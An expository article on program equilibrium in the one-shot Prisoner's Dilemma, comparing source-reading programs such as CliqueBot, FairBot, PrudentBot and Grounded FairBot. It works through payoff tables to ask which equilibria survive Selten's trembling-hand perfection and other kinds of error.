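# Trembling-hand perfection and error-robust refinements of program equilibrium

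## What are program equilibrium and trembling-hand perfection?

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that chooses a move for them. Each program can read the other's source code. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Game theorists study program equilibria mainly because they let two self-interested players cooperate where ordinary analysis predicts they will not. Trembling-hand perfection is an older idea, introduced by the economist Reinhard Selten, that rules out equilibria that hold only if nobody ever makes a mistake.

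The two ideas meet because program games have a great many equilibria, and some of them look very sensitive to error.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which goes back to work by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher in 1950 and owes its name to Albert Tucker. Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Suppose a player's own payoffs are these:

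| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 2 | S = −1 |
| Defect | T = 3 | P = 0 |

A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other player defects. Defection is better by 1 whatever the other player does, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. Two players who each look after themselves therefore end up with 0 each, when both could have had 2. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out a common view that the puzzle shows a conflict between individual and group rationality.

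Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If one player cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q, the first player's expected payoff is 3q − p and the second's is 3p − q.

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, took up Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument for cooperating. According to this argument, two perfectly rational players who face the same problem with the same information will make the same choice, so they will either both cooperate or both defect, and both cooperating is better. Howard called the argument unusual, and to avoid the questions it raises about free will and backwards causation, he replaced the players with programs. Anyone can check whether two programs are the same, while it is hard to establish whether two people reason alike.

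### Games between programs

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the idea its present name and form. Each player writes a program in an agreed language. A computer runs the two programs, and each has access to the text of both. Each program outputs a move, or a probability for each move, and the players receive the payoffs in the table. A program must halt against every opponent, which Tennenholtz guaranteed by using a language without loops. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, in which the strategies are programs.

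Handing the move over to a program would change nothing by itself. A program that counts to ten and then defects is just a slow way of defecting. The access to source code is what matters, because one program can now make its move depend on the other's text. The simplest useful example is a program that later authors named CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(X):
    if the text of X is identical to my own text: return C
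    else: return D
```

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. Each copy compares the two texts, finds them identical and cooperates, so each player gets 2. If one player instead submits a program with any other text, the remaining CliqueBot defects. The deviator then gets 0 if the new program defects, −1 if it cooperates, and at most 0 if it randomizes. Every deviation therefore leaves the deviator worse off, which makes this a strict equilibrium. Defection still dominates cooperation in the underlying game, but a player cannot switch to defection without changing the program's text and so causing the other program to defect.

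How can a program compare an opponent with itself? If it contained a full copy of its own text, the copy would have to contain a copy, and so on. Tennenholtz's language sidesteps the problem with a built-in expression for "my program". Howard did it the hard way, in 37 lines of BASIC. The first half of his program is a list of instructions and the second half stores the same instructions as data. The program reads the opponent's listing line by line and checks it against the stored lines twice, once as instructions and once as data. He called the resulting strategy MIRROR and imagined a tournament between five copies of it and five unconditional defectors, in which everyone plays everyone else once. With the payoffs above, each MIRROR program would collect 8 and each defector nothing. (With Howard's own payoffs, where mutual defection pays 1, the totals are 13 and 9.)

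As his paper went to press, Howard discovered that R. P. McAfee had already reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Tennenholtz's paper also contains the program and adds a much more general theorem.

A player's punishment payoff is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold that player down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 0, since a player who faces certain defection can get 0 by defecting too and cannot get more. Tennenholtz proved that any combination of moves, including random ones, can be produced by some program equilibrium if it gives every player at least their punishment payoff. The programs are versions of CliqueBot with different instructions. Each plays its part of the chosen combination if the texts match and plays the punishment if they do not. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. They usually concern games that the same players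 repeat many times, but here a single round is enough.

The theorem allows cooperation in equilibrium, but it also allows many other outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it covers every pair of cooperation probabilities p and q for which 3q − p and 3p − q are both at least 0. For example, there is a program equilibrium in which the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates one time in three, which gives them payoffs of 0 and about 2.67. Two copies of DefectBot, the program that always defects, are also an equilibrium, because nothing earns more than 0 against a program that never cooperates. We therefore learn little from knowing that a pair of programs is an equilibrium, and would like a further test that separates the sensible pairs from the rest.

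### Why exact matching is fragile

Small differences in program text can break the cooperative equilibrium. If one of two CliqueBots has an extra space, their texts no longer match, so both defect and each player's payoff drops from 2 to 0, although neither player meant anything different. Howard saw at once that copies of his program with different spacing would fall into types that cooperate among themselves and defect against each other. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, makes the same point with a stray comment in the code, and adds that a version in C++ and a version in Python would defect against each other. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, point out that Howard wrote in BASIC while McAfee used a formula of recursion theory. Their two programs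 would not have matched, although both men had the same idea.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) therefore calls the equilibrium "fragile" and doubts that it would arise in practice. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer extend this criticism to all the equilibria in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, because those equilibria all rely on the same comparison of texts. Two players who can talk beforehand can avoid the problem by agreeing on a text and both submitting it. The problem remains when people write their programs separately, perhaps years apart, and for programs that do more than play one small game.

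CliqueBot could accept a list of texts instead of a single one, but someone would have to think of every acceptable partner in advance. A more ambitious remedy is a program that responds to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent is written. Three such programs matter most.

*Loebian cooperation version 2* (Slepnev, 2012) described a program that would cooperate with any sufficiently similar program, regardless of coding style or comments. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) developed the idea under the name FairBot. In the pseudocode, X(FairBot) is the move that program X makes against FairBot.

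```
FairBot(X):
    if there is a proof that X(FairBot) = C: return C
    else: return D
```

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, because that is trivial to prove. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, both find the proof they are searching for. FairBot is an idealisation, since a search through all possible proofs may never end. A practical version, DupocBot, searches only proofs up to a fixed length and defects if it finds none. Critch proved that two DupocBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

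FairBot never cooperates while its opponent defects, provided that the axioms behind its proofs are sound. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, as is DefectBot, since it never cooperates, but CooperateBot is not.

FairBot's inventors nonetheless saw a defect in it. It takes 2 from CooperateBot when 3 is available at no risk. Their second program, PrudentBot, collects the difference:

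```
PrudentBot(X):
    if there is a proof that X(PrudentBot) = C
       and a proof that X(DefectBot) = D: return C
    else: return D
```

The second condition tests whether the opponent can tell a defector from a cooperator. FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot, so PrudentBot cooperates with them. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. The proof for the second condition has to use a slightly stronger set of axioms than the proof for the first, one that includes the assumption that the first set is consistent. This is because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and the weaker axioms cannot establish that no such proof exists.

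LaVictoire and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to defend taking advantage of CooperateBot. Someone with a cold is arguably in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting friends. The example shows that some things that fit the description of CooperateBot deserve no consideration, but it is less clear that this is true of a program that another person has submitted in good faith.

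The third program runs its opponent instead of proving things about it. Howard had already considered the obvious version, which simulates the opponent and responds to the result, and had seen that two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld's solution is a small probability ε of cooperating without looking:

```
GroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability ε: return C
    otherwise: run X(GroundedFairBot) and return the result
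```

When two Grounded FairBots meet, each simulation may start another one inside it, but every run has probability ε of stopping there and returning C. A chain therefore takes 1/ε runs on average, or 20 if ε is 5%. Each earlier run copies the C from the run inside it, so both programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Grounded FairBot can be exploited slightly. Against DefectBot it cooperates with probability ε, so it loses ε on average, while DefectBot gains 3ε. When ε is small, that gain is far below the 2 that cooperation would have earned, so it gives players no incentive to defect.

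All three programs seem sturdier than CliqueBot, but it is harder to say what "sturdier" means. Oesterheld acknowledged in a 2026 podcast interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that robustness in this literature is an intuition many people find compelling, not a formal solution concept like Nash equilibrium or trembling-hand equilibrium. A game theorist who visited the poster on his work with Cooper and Conitzer had found the lack of a formal definition strange. Game theory already has formal ways to test whether an equilibrium survives mistakes, of which Selten's is the best known.

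### Selten's trembling hand

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to what the other player is supposed to do, but it can be a bad reply to anything else. *Strategic Equilibrium*, a survey of the field by van Damme (2002), explains that this condition is too weak because some equilibria rest on threats that no rational player would carry out. Such a threat doesn't lower the payoff of the player who makes it, as long as the player never has to act on it.

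Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, made sure that every occasion comes up, at least with some tiny probability. He supposed that players now and then do something they did not intend, as if a hand had trembled on the way to the button. (He had already used the word "perfect" for a weaker requirement in 1965, and in the abstract of the later paper he called that earlier use premature.)

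To apply the test to a game in which each player has finitely many strategies, we first perturb the game by requiring each player to use every strategy with at least some small positive probability. Players in the perturbed game can therefore use only totally mixed strategies, which give every option a positive probability. We then find an equilibrium of the perturbed game, in which each player gives any option that is not a best reply only the minimum required probability. Finally, we let the minimum probabilities shrink to zero. Any limit of the resulting equilibria is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of the original game.

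An equivalent definition is easier to use. A pair of strategies (σ₁, σ₂) is trembling-hand perfect if some sequence of totally mixed pairs (σ₁ᵏ, σ₂ᵏ) converges to it such that, for every k, σ₁ is a best reply to σ₂ᵏ and σ₂ is a best reply to σ₁ᵏ. Every trembling-hand perfect pair is a Nash equilibrium, and every finite game has at least one.

The word "some" makes the test lenient. An equilibrium passes if it survives at least one pattern of vanishing mistakes, even if it fails under others that seem just as likely. Stricter tests, such as proper equilibrium, limit which mistakes can be more common than others.

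In the bare Prisoner's Dilemma the test has nothing to do. There is only one Nash equilibrium, and defection is the best reply to everything. A different game with two strategies each shows it at work. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| B | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

Both (A, A) and (B, B) are Nash equilibria, because neither player can gain by switching alone. A player who switches from (A, A) drops from 1 to 0, and a player who switches from (B, B) still gets 2.

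Now suppose that the column player intends B but plays A by mistake with probability μ. The row player expects 2(1 − μ) = 2 − 2μ from B and μ + 2(1 − μ) = 2 − μ from A, so A is better by μ, however small μ is. B is therefore not a best reply to any totally mixed strategy, and (B, B) is not trembling-hand perfect. If the column player instead intends A but plays B by mistake with probability μ, the row player expects 1 + μ from A and only 2μ from B. A remains the best reply, so (A, A) is trembling-hand perfect.

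The equilibrium that fails here gives each player a payoff of 2, and the one that passes gives each player 1, so an equilibrium can be safe against trembles and still be worse for everyone. Selten's definition does not favour cooperation as such. If the test favours cooperative programs, it must be because of how those programs respond to one another.

The problem with B applies to every weakly dominated strategy. One strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well against everything the opponent might do and strictly better against at least one thing. In the table, A weakly dominates B because the two do equally well against B and A does better against A. A totally mixed opponent plays every strategy with some probability, including any against which the dominated strategy does worse, so a weakly dominated strategy is never a best reply to such an opponent. Therefore, no trembling-hand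 perfect equilibrium contains a weakly dominated strategy, whatever the number of players.

With two players the converse is also true, so a Nash equilibrium of a finite two-player game is trembling-hand perfect exactly when neither player's strategy is weakly dominated. If player 1's equilibrium strategy σ₁ is not weakly dominated, then by a standard result it is a best reply to some totally mixed strategy τ of the opponent. It is also a best reply to the opponent's equilibrium strategy σ₂, and therefore to any mixture of σ₂ and τ. Mixtures that give τ positive probability are totally mixed, and they converge to σ₂ as that probability shrinks to zero. The same argument for player 2 completes the sequence that the definition requires.

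The dominating strategy may be a mixture, so comparing pure strategies in pairs can miss a domination. Suppose strategy A earns 1 against each of two opponents, B earns 3 against the first and 0 against the second, and C earns 0 against the first and 3 against the second. Neither B nor C dominates A, but a coin flip between them does, because it earns 1.5 on average against each opponent.

With two players, deciding whether an equilibrium is perfect is easy, because it only requires checking for dominated strategies. With three or more players, an equilibrium can be free of dominated strategies and still not be perfect. *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard* (2008) shows that for three players even deciding whether a given equilibrium is perfect is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P equals NP.

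Selten's treatment works only for finite games, as Carbonell-Nicolau (2011) emphasises in *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, but a programming language normally allows infinitely many programs, if only because one can always add another comment. The simplest solution is to let the players choose from a library, a finite set of programs fixed in advance. The game between programs then becomes an ordinary payoff table with one row and one column for each program, and the dominance test applies to it directly.

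## Where can a mistake enter a game between programs?

In a game where each player chooses only once, Selten's trembles can happen only when a player picks a strategy. In a program game the strategy is a program, and mistakes can also happen at any of the steps after a player chooses it. The program has to reach the computer and read the other program's text. Many programs then predict what the other one will do. Finally, the program returns a move and the computer carries it out.

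### Four kinds of slip

A submission slip happens when a player means to submit one program but, with probability μ, submits another program from the library. For example, someone might attach the wrong file, or an editor might add a space on saving. Both programs then read and respond to what the players actually submitted. The payoff table stays the same, and only the players' choices become random. If every program in the library has some chance of being submitted by mistake, this is Selten's perturbed game with programs as the strategies. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) still uses Selten's definition.

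In a reading slip, both players submit the right programs, but with probability η a program receives the wrong text in place of its opponent's. It makes the move it would make against that text, while its opponent is unaffected. For example, if one of two CliqueBots misreads the other's text as containing an extra space, it defects while the other cooperates, so it gets 3 and the other gets −1. If one program's text had really contained the extra space, both would have defected.

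In a prediction slip, the program has the right text but reaches the wrong conclusion about the opponent's move, again with probability η. For example, Grounded FairBot's simulation might return D when the true result is C. FairBot's natural prediction slip is to miss a proof that exists, because it cannot prove something false if its axioms are sound and its search works properly. CliqueBot makes no predictions, so it cannot make this mistake.

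An execution slip happens when a program returns the right move but the computer plays the other one. If slips occur with probability δ and both programs return C, each player cooperates with probability 1 − δ and has an expected payoff of 3(1 − δ) − (1 − δ) = 2 − 2δ. A time limit can have a similar effect. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) assigns a default move, such as D, to programs that never halt. Under a time limit with the same default, a slow program that was about to cooperate would defect.

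Reading, prediction and execution slips change the entries in the payoff table but not the players' choices, so Selten's definition for one-shot games does not apply to them directly. The natural counterpart is to ask whether a pair of programs is still an equilibrium in the altered table as η or δ shrinks to zero. Selten's work on games with several moves is a closer precedent for execution slips, because he let players tremble at every point where they might have to act. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) extends this to games drawn as causal diagrams and sets a minimum probability for every action in each set of circumstances a player might face. For a program, the circumstances would be the opponent's text, so every program would occasionally make the wrong move against every opponent.

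Work on repeated games shows why it is useful to distinguish kinds of error: a strategy can withstand one and not another. *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors* (Ioannou, 2011) studies simple machines that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and defines implementation errors (the machine makes the wrong move) separately from perception errors (it registers the wrong move by its opponent). After defecting by mistake, Contrite Tit for Tat accepts the opponent's retaliation without retaliating in turn, which restores cooperation. If it wrongly registers a defection by the opponent, it retaliates but does not then accept the opponent's response as deserved, so the retaliation continues.

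### Slips inside simulations and slips in the source

How much damage a slip does also depends on whether the other program can encounter it before moving. Suppose two Grounded FairBots with ε = 5% play each other, with an execution slip of δ = 1%. If the slip comes from a faulty connection that corrupts the final move, it happens only in the real run. All simulations run correctly and end in C, so each player cooperates 99% of the time and has an expected payoff of 1.98.

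Now suppose that the fault is in the program, so that it can recur every time anyone runs it. A wrong move deep in the chain of simulations gets copied all the way up, unless another slip happens to reverse it. Let c be the probability that a run ends in C. Before its own slip, a run arrives at C with probability 0.05 + 0.95c. The slip then reverses the move 1% of the time, so

c = 0.99(0.05 + 0.95c) + 0.01(0.95 − 0.95c) = 0.059 + 0.931c.

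This gives c = 0.059/0.069, or about 0.855, and each player's expected payoff is 2c, or about 1.71. The same 1% fault now lowers that payoff by 0.29 instead of 0.02.

A programmer cannot easily confine mistakes to simulated runs or to real ones. Cooper and colleagues note that in their generalisation of Grounded FairBot, a simulated program cannot tell that it is in a simulation. Unless the programs share a source of random numbers, mistakes in a simulation and in the real run are independent. Without a shared source, Oesterheld said in his interview with Filan, the simulated back-and-forth is "complete fiction". A program may punish a defection that happened only in its own simulation, while the real opponent cooperates. With three players, two may simulate the third and get different results, so only one punishes.

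A slip can also change the opponent's response by being visible in the source. Take two FairBots with an execution slip of δ = 1%. If the fault is in the hardware and neither program's reasoning allows for it, both find their proofs that the other cooperates, and each player expects 1.98. But suppose both programs contain the line "with probability 1%, return the other move". Neither program is then certain to cooperate, so sound axioms cannot prove that it will. Both searches fail, both programs choose D, and each player expects 2δ, or 0.02. A smaller δ does not help, because any visible chance of defection blocks the proof. A programmer could loosen the condition and look for a proof that the opponent cooperates with high probability, but that would be a different program. Two CliqueBots that both contain the extra line still have identical texts, so each player still expects 1.98.

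The table shows what happens to mutual cooperation between two copies of a program when a slip affects one of them. For submission and reading, the slip is very mild, a single extra space.

| | Submission: one copy goes in with an extra space | Reading: one copy reads an extra space that is not there | Prediction: one copy predicts D instead of C | Execution: the computer plays D instead of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
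| CliqueBot | Lost: both defect | Lost: one defects | Cannot happen | Lost in that match only |
| Grounded FairBot | Kept | Kept | Lost in that match, and in some others if simulated runs slip too | Lost in that match, and in some others if simulated runs slip too |
| FairBot | Kept | Kept | Lost in that match, and in all others if the source shows the slip | Lost in that match, and in all others if the source shows the slip |

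Larger submission slips can end cooperation in every row. If a player submits DefectBot by mistake, CliqueBot and FairBot defect, and Grounded FairBot defects with probability 1 − ε. Other large slips are harmless, such as mixing up the files for Grounded FairBot and a proof-based FairBot. Their code has almost nothing in common, but *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that they cooperate with each other.

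### Two meanings of "robust"

CliqueBot does badly in the table when there is an extra space, but this does not mean it fails Selten's test. Suppose both players intend to submit the same CliqueBot, but each independently submits a particular reformatted copy instead with probability μ = 0.01. The copy is also a CliqueBot and cooperates only with its own text. The two texts match if neither player slips or if both do, which has probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802, so each player expects a payoff of about 1.96.

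Against an opponent who submits the original 99% of the time and the copy 1% of the time, the original earns 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. The copy earns 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, and every other program earns at most 0. The original is therefore the best reply, and it remains a best reply until μ reaches one half.

The players' incentives are very secure, but both players lose the full 2 whenever their texts differ. The average payoff is high only because mismatches are rare. Suppose two people write CliqueBot separately, and there are ten equally likely ways to lay out the text. They match one time in ten, so each expects 0.2. All ten versions are still best replies, because each earns 0.2 and anything else earns at most 0. Neither person has a reason to switch, even though they rarely cooperate. If they both wrote FairBot or Grounded FairBot, they would each get 2 every time, whichever layouts they used.

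"Robust" can mean that a program remains a best reply when mistakes are possible, or that the players still get the cooperative payoff when mistakes happen. CliqueBot is robust only in the first sense, and CooperateBot only in the second. Two CooperateBots cooperate whatever they misread, but either player would gain by switching to DefectBot.

Selten's test covers only incentives. It does not reveal CliqueBot's weakness, because it takes μ to zero, and the average payoff returns to 2 in that limit. To see the loss, we have to hold the error rate fixed or look at the matches where a slip occurs. Oesterheld made much the same distinction in the interview, when discussing the programs in his paper with Cooper and Conitzer that use shared random numbers. He said that being an equilibrium makes them robust to all kinds of deviations, but that the players must coordinate on the random numbers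 to get the equilibrium payoff. If they choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still halt, but their behavior is much harder to predict.

### How far researchers have formalised this

No published paper appears to define an error-based refinement of program equilibrium, in the way that trembling-hand perfection refines Nash equilibrium. Oesterheld remarked in February 2026 that robustness is not yet a formal solution concept, and this still seems to be true. Recent papers, including *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), use plain Nash equilibrium. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) does the same in a setting where players choose numerical parameters instead of programs, and it leaves noisy transparency to future work.

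The closest formal model concerns reading. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) give each program a probability distribution over the library in place of its opponent's text. The distribution depends on the real opponent but need not identify it. Their version of DupocBot cooperates if the programs it can prove would cooperate have a high enough total probability. Unlike the original, this version can be exploited, because the real opponent may not be one of those programs. The model differs from misreading, in which a program gets one wrong text and no indication of uncertainty. The paper again uses Nash equilibrium, at a fixed level of transparency, and does not examine which equilibria of the original game survive as the uncertainty shrinks to zero.

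*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) assumes that programs read each other exactly and places the error in the players' beliefs. In its example, two players submit programs to agree on one of three meeting times. Each has a favourite, and they get nothing if the programs choose different times. Each player wrongly expects the other's program to give way to an unconditional demand, so both submit one and they don't meet. Neither has slipped in any of the four ways, since both programs do exactly what the players intended. The paper uses subjective equilibrium for such cases, which requires only that each program is the best choice given the beliefs of the player who submitted it.

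Nobody has written down a definition for slips because, according to Oesterheld, it is hard to say which deviations should be harmless. An extra space clearly should be, but a program that cooperates 95% of the time is a harder case. FairBot cannot prove that the program will cooperate, so it defects, just as it does against DefectBot, and the program's expected payoff is −0.95. Grounded FairBot with ε = 5% responds almost in proportion. It cooperates about 95% of the time, which gives the other player about 1.91, a little less than full cooperation would have earned. Grounded FairBot's response seems more sensible if the 5% is an accident. It is less obvious how much to punish deliberate defection, and the two cases can look identical in the code.

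Private random numbers raise a similar problem. The shared-randomness programs of Cooper and colleagues can punish an opponent just for using private randomness. Oesterheld accepted that this may be too strict, since private randomness is often harmless. But it can also help an opponent do harm, as when a thief chooses at random among 20 things to steal and nobody can predict which one to guard.

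Simulation-based programs treat opponents that act the same alike. Filan pointed out a difficulty with making this a general rule. Compare "if the texts are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" with "if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". They look like two ways of writing one program, but each cooperates only with its own text, so they do not act the same and the rule allows them to defect against each other. Requiring programs to respond only to simulated behaviour is not enough either, because a program could still tell texts apart by running its opponent against various CliqueBots. Cooper and colleagues therefore use a recursive definition, in which a simulation-based program may run its opponent only against other simulation-based programs.

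Selten's approach avoids having to draw this line, because it allows for every possible mistake, harmless or not.

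## Which program equilibria are trembling-hand perfect?

If a player might submit any program by mistake, trembling-hand perfection excludes no pure equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. (An equilibrium is pure if each player settles on one program instead of choosing at random among several.) It can exclude equilibria only when the library of programs is small, and the result then depends heavily on which programs the library contains.

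### Why nothing fails when every program is allowed

Take any program p, and write a second program that cooperates with p and with nothing else:

```
LoyalTo_p(X):
    if the text of X is identical to the text of p: return C
    else: return D
```

LoyalTo_p is easier to write than CliqueBot because it stores another program's text rather than its own. Against LoyalTo_p, p gets 2 if it cooperates, 3 if it defects, and something in between if it randomizes. LoyalTo_p defects against every other program, so those programs get at most 0. Every program p therefore has an opponent, LoyalTo_p, against which it scores at least 2 more than any alternative.

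Suppose that p and q form a pure equilibrium. The second player intends q but slips with probability μ. A share 1 − ν of the slips goes to LoyalTo_p, and the remaining share ν is spread over all the other programs. We compare p with an alternative program against this opponent.

- If the second player submits q as intended, p does at least as well as the alternative, because p and q are an equilibrium.
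- If the slip is to LoyalTo_p, p does better by at least 2.
- If the slip is to anything else, p may do worse, but by no more than 4, since payoffs run from −1 to 3.

Overall, p is ahead by at least

μ[2(1 − ν) − 4ν] = μ(2 − 6ν),

which is positive as long as ν is below one third. So p is the only best reply, however small μ is. The same argument with LoyalTo_q covers the other player, and letting μ shrink to zero gives the sequence that Selten's definition asks for. The library has to contain p, q and the two loyal programs, but it makes no difference what else it contains. It can even be infinite, since one can give infinitely many texts positive probabilities that add up to ν.

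The argument assumes that p halts when it reads LoyalTo_p, which Tennenholtz's language guarantees. If programs that never halt play D by default, as in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, a p that never halts would get 3. The argument would fail only if the rules disqualified programs that run forever and p were one of them. None of the familiar programs has this problem. FairBot and Grounded FairBot cooperate with their loyal partners, and CliqueBot defects because its partner's text differs from its own.

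Mutual DefectBot and mutual CliqueBot are therefore trembling-hand perfect, as is the lopsided equilibrium from Tennenholtz's folk theorem in which one player always cooperates and gets 0.

Barasz and colleagues made a similar argument earlier. While looking for a sense in which PrudentBot might be optimal, they noticed that no program can be the best choice against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of the program's code. Banning comparisons of text does not remove the problem. Barasz and colleagues studied what they call modal agents, programs whose moves depend only on what they can prove about the opponent's moves against them and against simpler programs. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot is not. For any two modal agents that behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. The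 first gets at least 2 against this opponent and the second gets at most 0, so no modal agent weakly dominates another that behaves differently.

They answered that such opponents are contrived. One of their examples is TrollBot, which cooperates with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. They did not expect TrollBots to arise naturally. If they are right, it makes sense to apply Selten's test to a short list of programs that people might actually submit.

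### Three programs, then four

Suppose the library contains only CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot. The table gives the payoff of the program on the left against the program at the top.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The pure equilibria are mutual DefectBot and mutual FairBot. There are also mixed equilibria in which the players sometimes use CooperateBot. If both players submit FairBot at least one third of the time and CooperateBot otherwise, each gets 2, and switching to DefectBot would earn no more. The test excludes all these mixtures because FairBot weakly dominates CooperateBot. The two programs earn the same against CooperateBot and against FairBot, but FairBot earns 1 more against DefectBot.

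For mutual DefectBot, suppose that a player who intends DefectBot submits CooperateBot by mistake with probability c and FairBot with probability f. DefectBot then expects 3c against this player, and FairBot expects 2c + 2f. (CooperateBot loses 1 in nearly every match, so we can ignore it.) DefectBot is a best reply exactly when

c ≥ 2f.

Mutual DefectBot therefore passes the test, but only when slips to CooperateBot are at least twice as likely as slips to FairBot. If each slip has probability 1%, DefectBot's expected payoff is 0.03 and FairBot's is 0.04, so a player who foresaw this would switch to FairBot.

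Mutual FairBot needs no such condition. If the opponent slips to CooperateBot with probability c and to DefectBot with probability d, the expected payoff is 2 − 2d for FairBot, 2 − 3d for CooperateBot and 3c for DefectBot. FairBot is therefore the best reply under every pattern of small slips. Both equilibria are nonetheless trembling-hand perfect under Selten's definition.

Now add PrudentBot, which exploits CooperateBot.

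| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot earns at least as much as each of the other three programs against every program in the table, so it weakly dominates all three. Of the five pure equilibria, which are mutual DefectBot and the four profiles in which each player submits FairBot or PrudentBot, only mutual PrudentBot is trembling-hand perfect.

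No pattern of slips within this library can make DefectBot a best reply. PrudentBot earns as much as DefectBot against CooperateBot and DefectBot, and it earns 2 against the other two programs, where DefectBot earns 0.

FairBot also fails, because it earns 2 against CooperateBot while PrudentBot earns 3. The two programs give the players the same payoffs unless somebody submits CooperateBot by mistake. That player then gets 2 against FairBot but −1 against PrudentBot, so the test eliminates the program that is more forgiving of mistakes. If players could agree to ignore CooperateBot because nobody should submit it, FairBot and PrudentBot would be equally good, but Selten's test does not allow that.

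Adding CliqueBot to this library would not help FairBot, since FairBot and PrudentBot both get 0 against it. The equilibrium in which both players choose CliqueBot would pass the test because it is strict. The test would then accept CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and PrudentBot, which exploits CooperateBot, but reject FairBot, the more generous conditional cooperator.

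### A reason to cooperate with CooperateBot

One more program is enough to change FairBot's fortunes. Duclaux and colleagues define TitForTatBot as a program that simulates its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result:

```
TitForTatBot(X):
    run X(CooperateBot) and return the result
```

Despite its name, it needs no history of earlier rounds. It cooperates with FairBot because FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot can prove that the program will cooperate, so it cooperates in return. The program defects against PrudentBot because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, and PrudentBot then finds no proof of cooperation and defects too.

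| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | TitForTatBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

PrudentBot now gains 1 over FairBot against CooperateBot but loses 2 against TitForTatBot. If c and t are the probabilities of slips to those two programs, FairBot does at least as well as PrudentBot when 2t ≥ c, so mutual FairBot is perfect again. Mutual PrudentBot also remains perfect, under slips with 2t ≤ c. Mutual DefectBot is still not perfect, since PrudentBot still dominates DefectBot.

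TitForTatBot cannot be part of a perfect equilibrium here, because FairBot weakly dominates it. FairBot can still be part of one because a player might submit TitForTatBot by accident.

In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld gave a reason why cooperating with CooperateBot may be wise. He considered an opponent who chooses at random from a hierarchy of programs. CooperateBot is at level 0. The level 1 program, TitForTatBot, cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. The level 2 program cooperates if its opponent cooperates with the level 1 program, and so on. A program that seems to be facing CooperateBot might be inside a simulation run by the level 1 program, which will decide whether to cooperate based on what the simulated program does.

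We can work out how likely the higher levels must be. Let wₙ be the probability that the opponent has submitted the program at level n. Cooperating with level n costs 1 whenever the opponent really is at level n. It brings in 3 whenever the opponent is at level n + 1, since that program copies the decision. Cooperating with level n is therefore worthwhile when

3wₙ₊₁ ≥ wₙ.

So if each level is at least one third as likely as the level below, the best reply is to cooperate at every level. Programs in the hierarchy also cooperate with one another, because every chain of simulations ends at CooperateBot. Two players who choose from the hierarchy in this way are in equilibrium and get 2 each.

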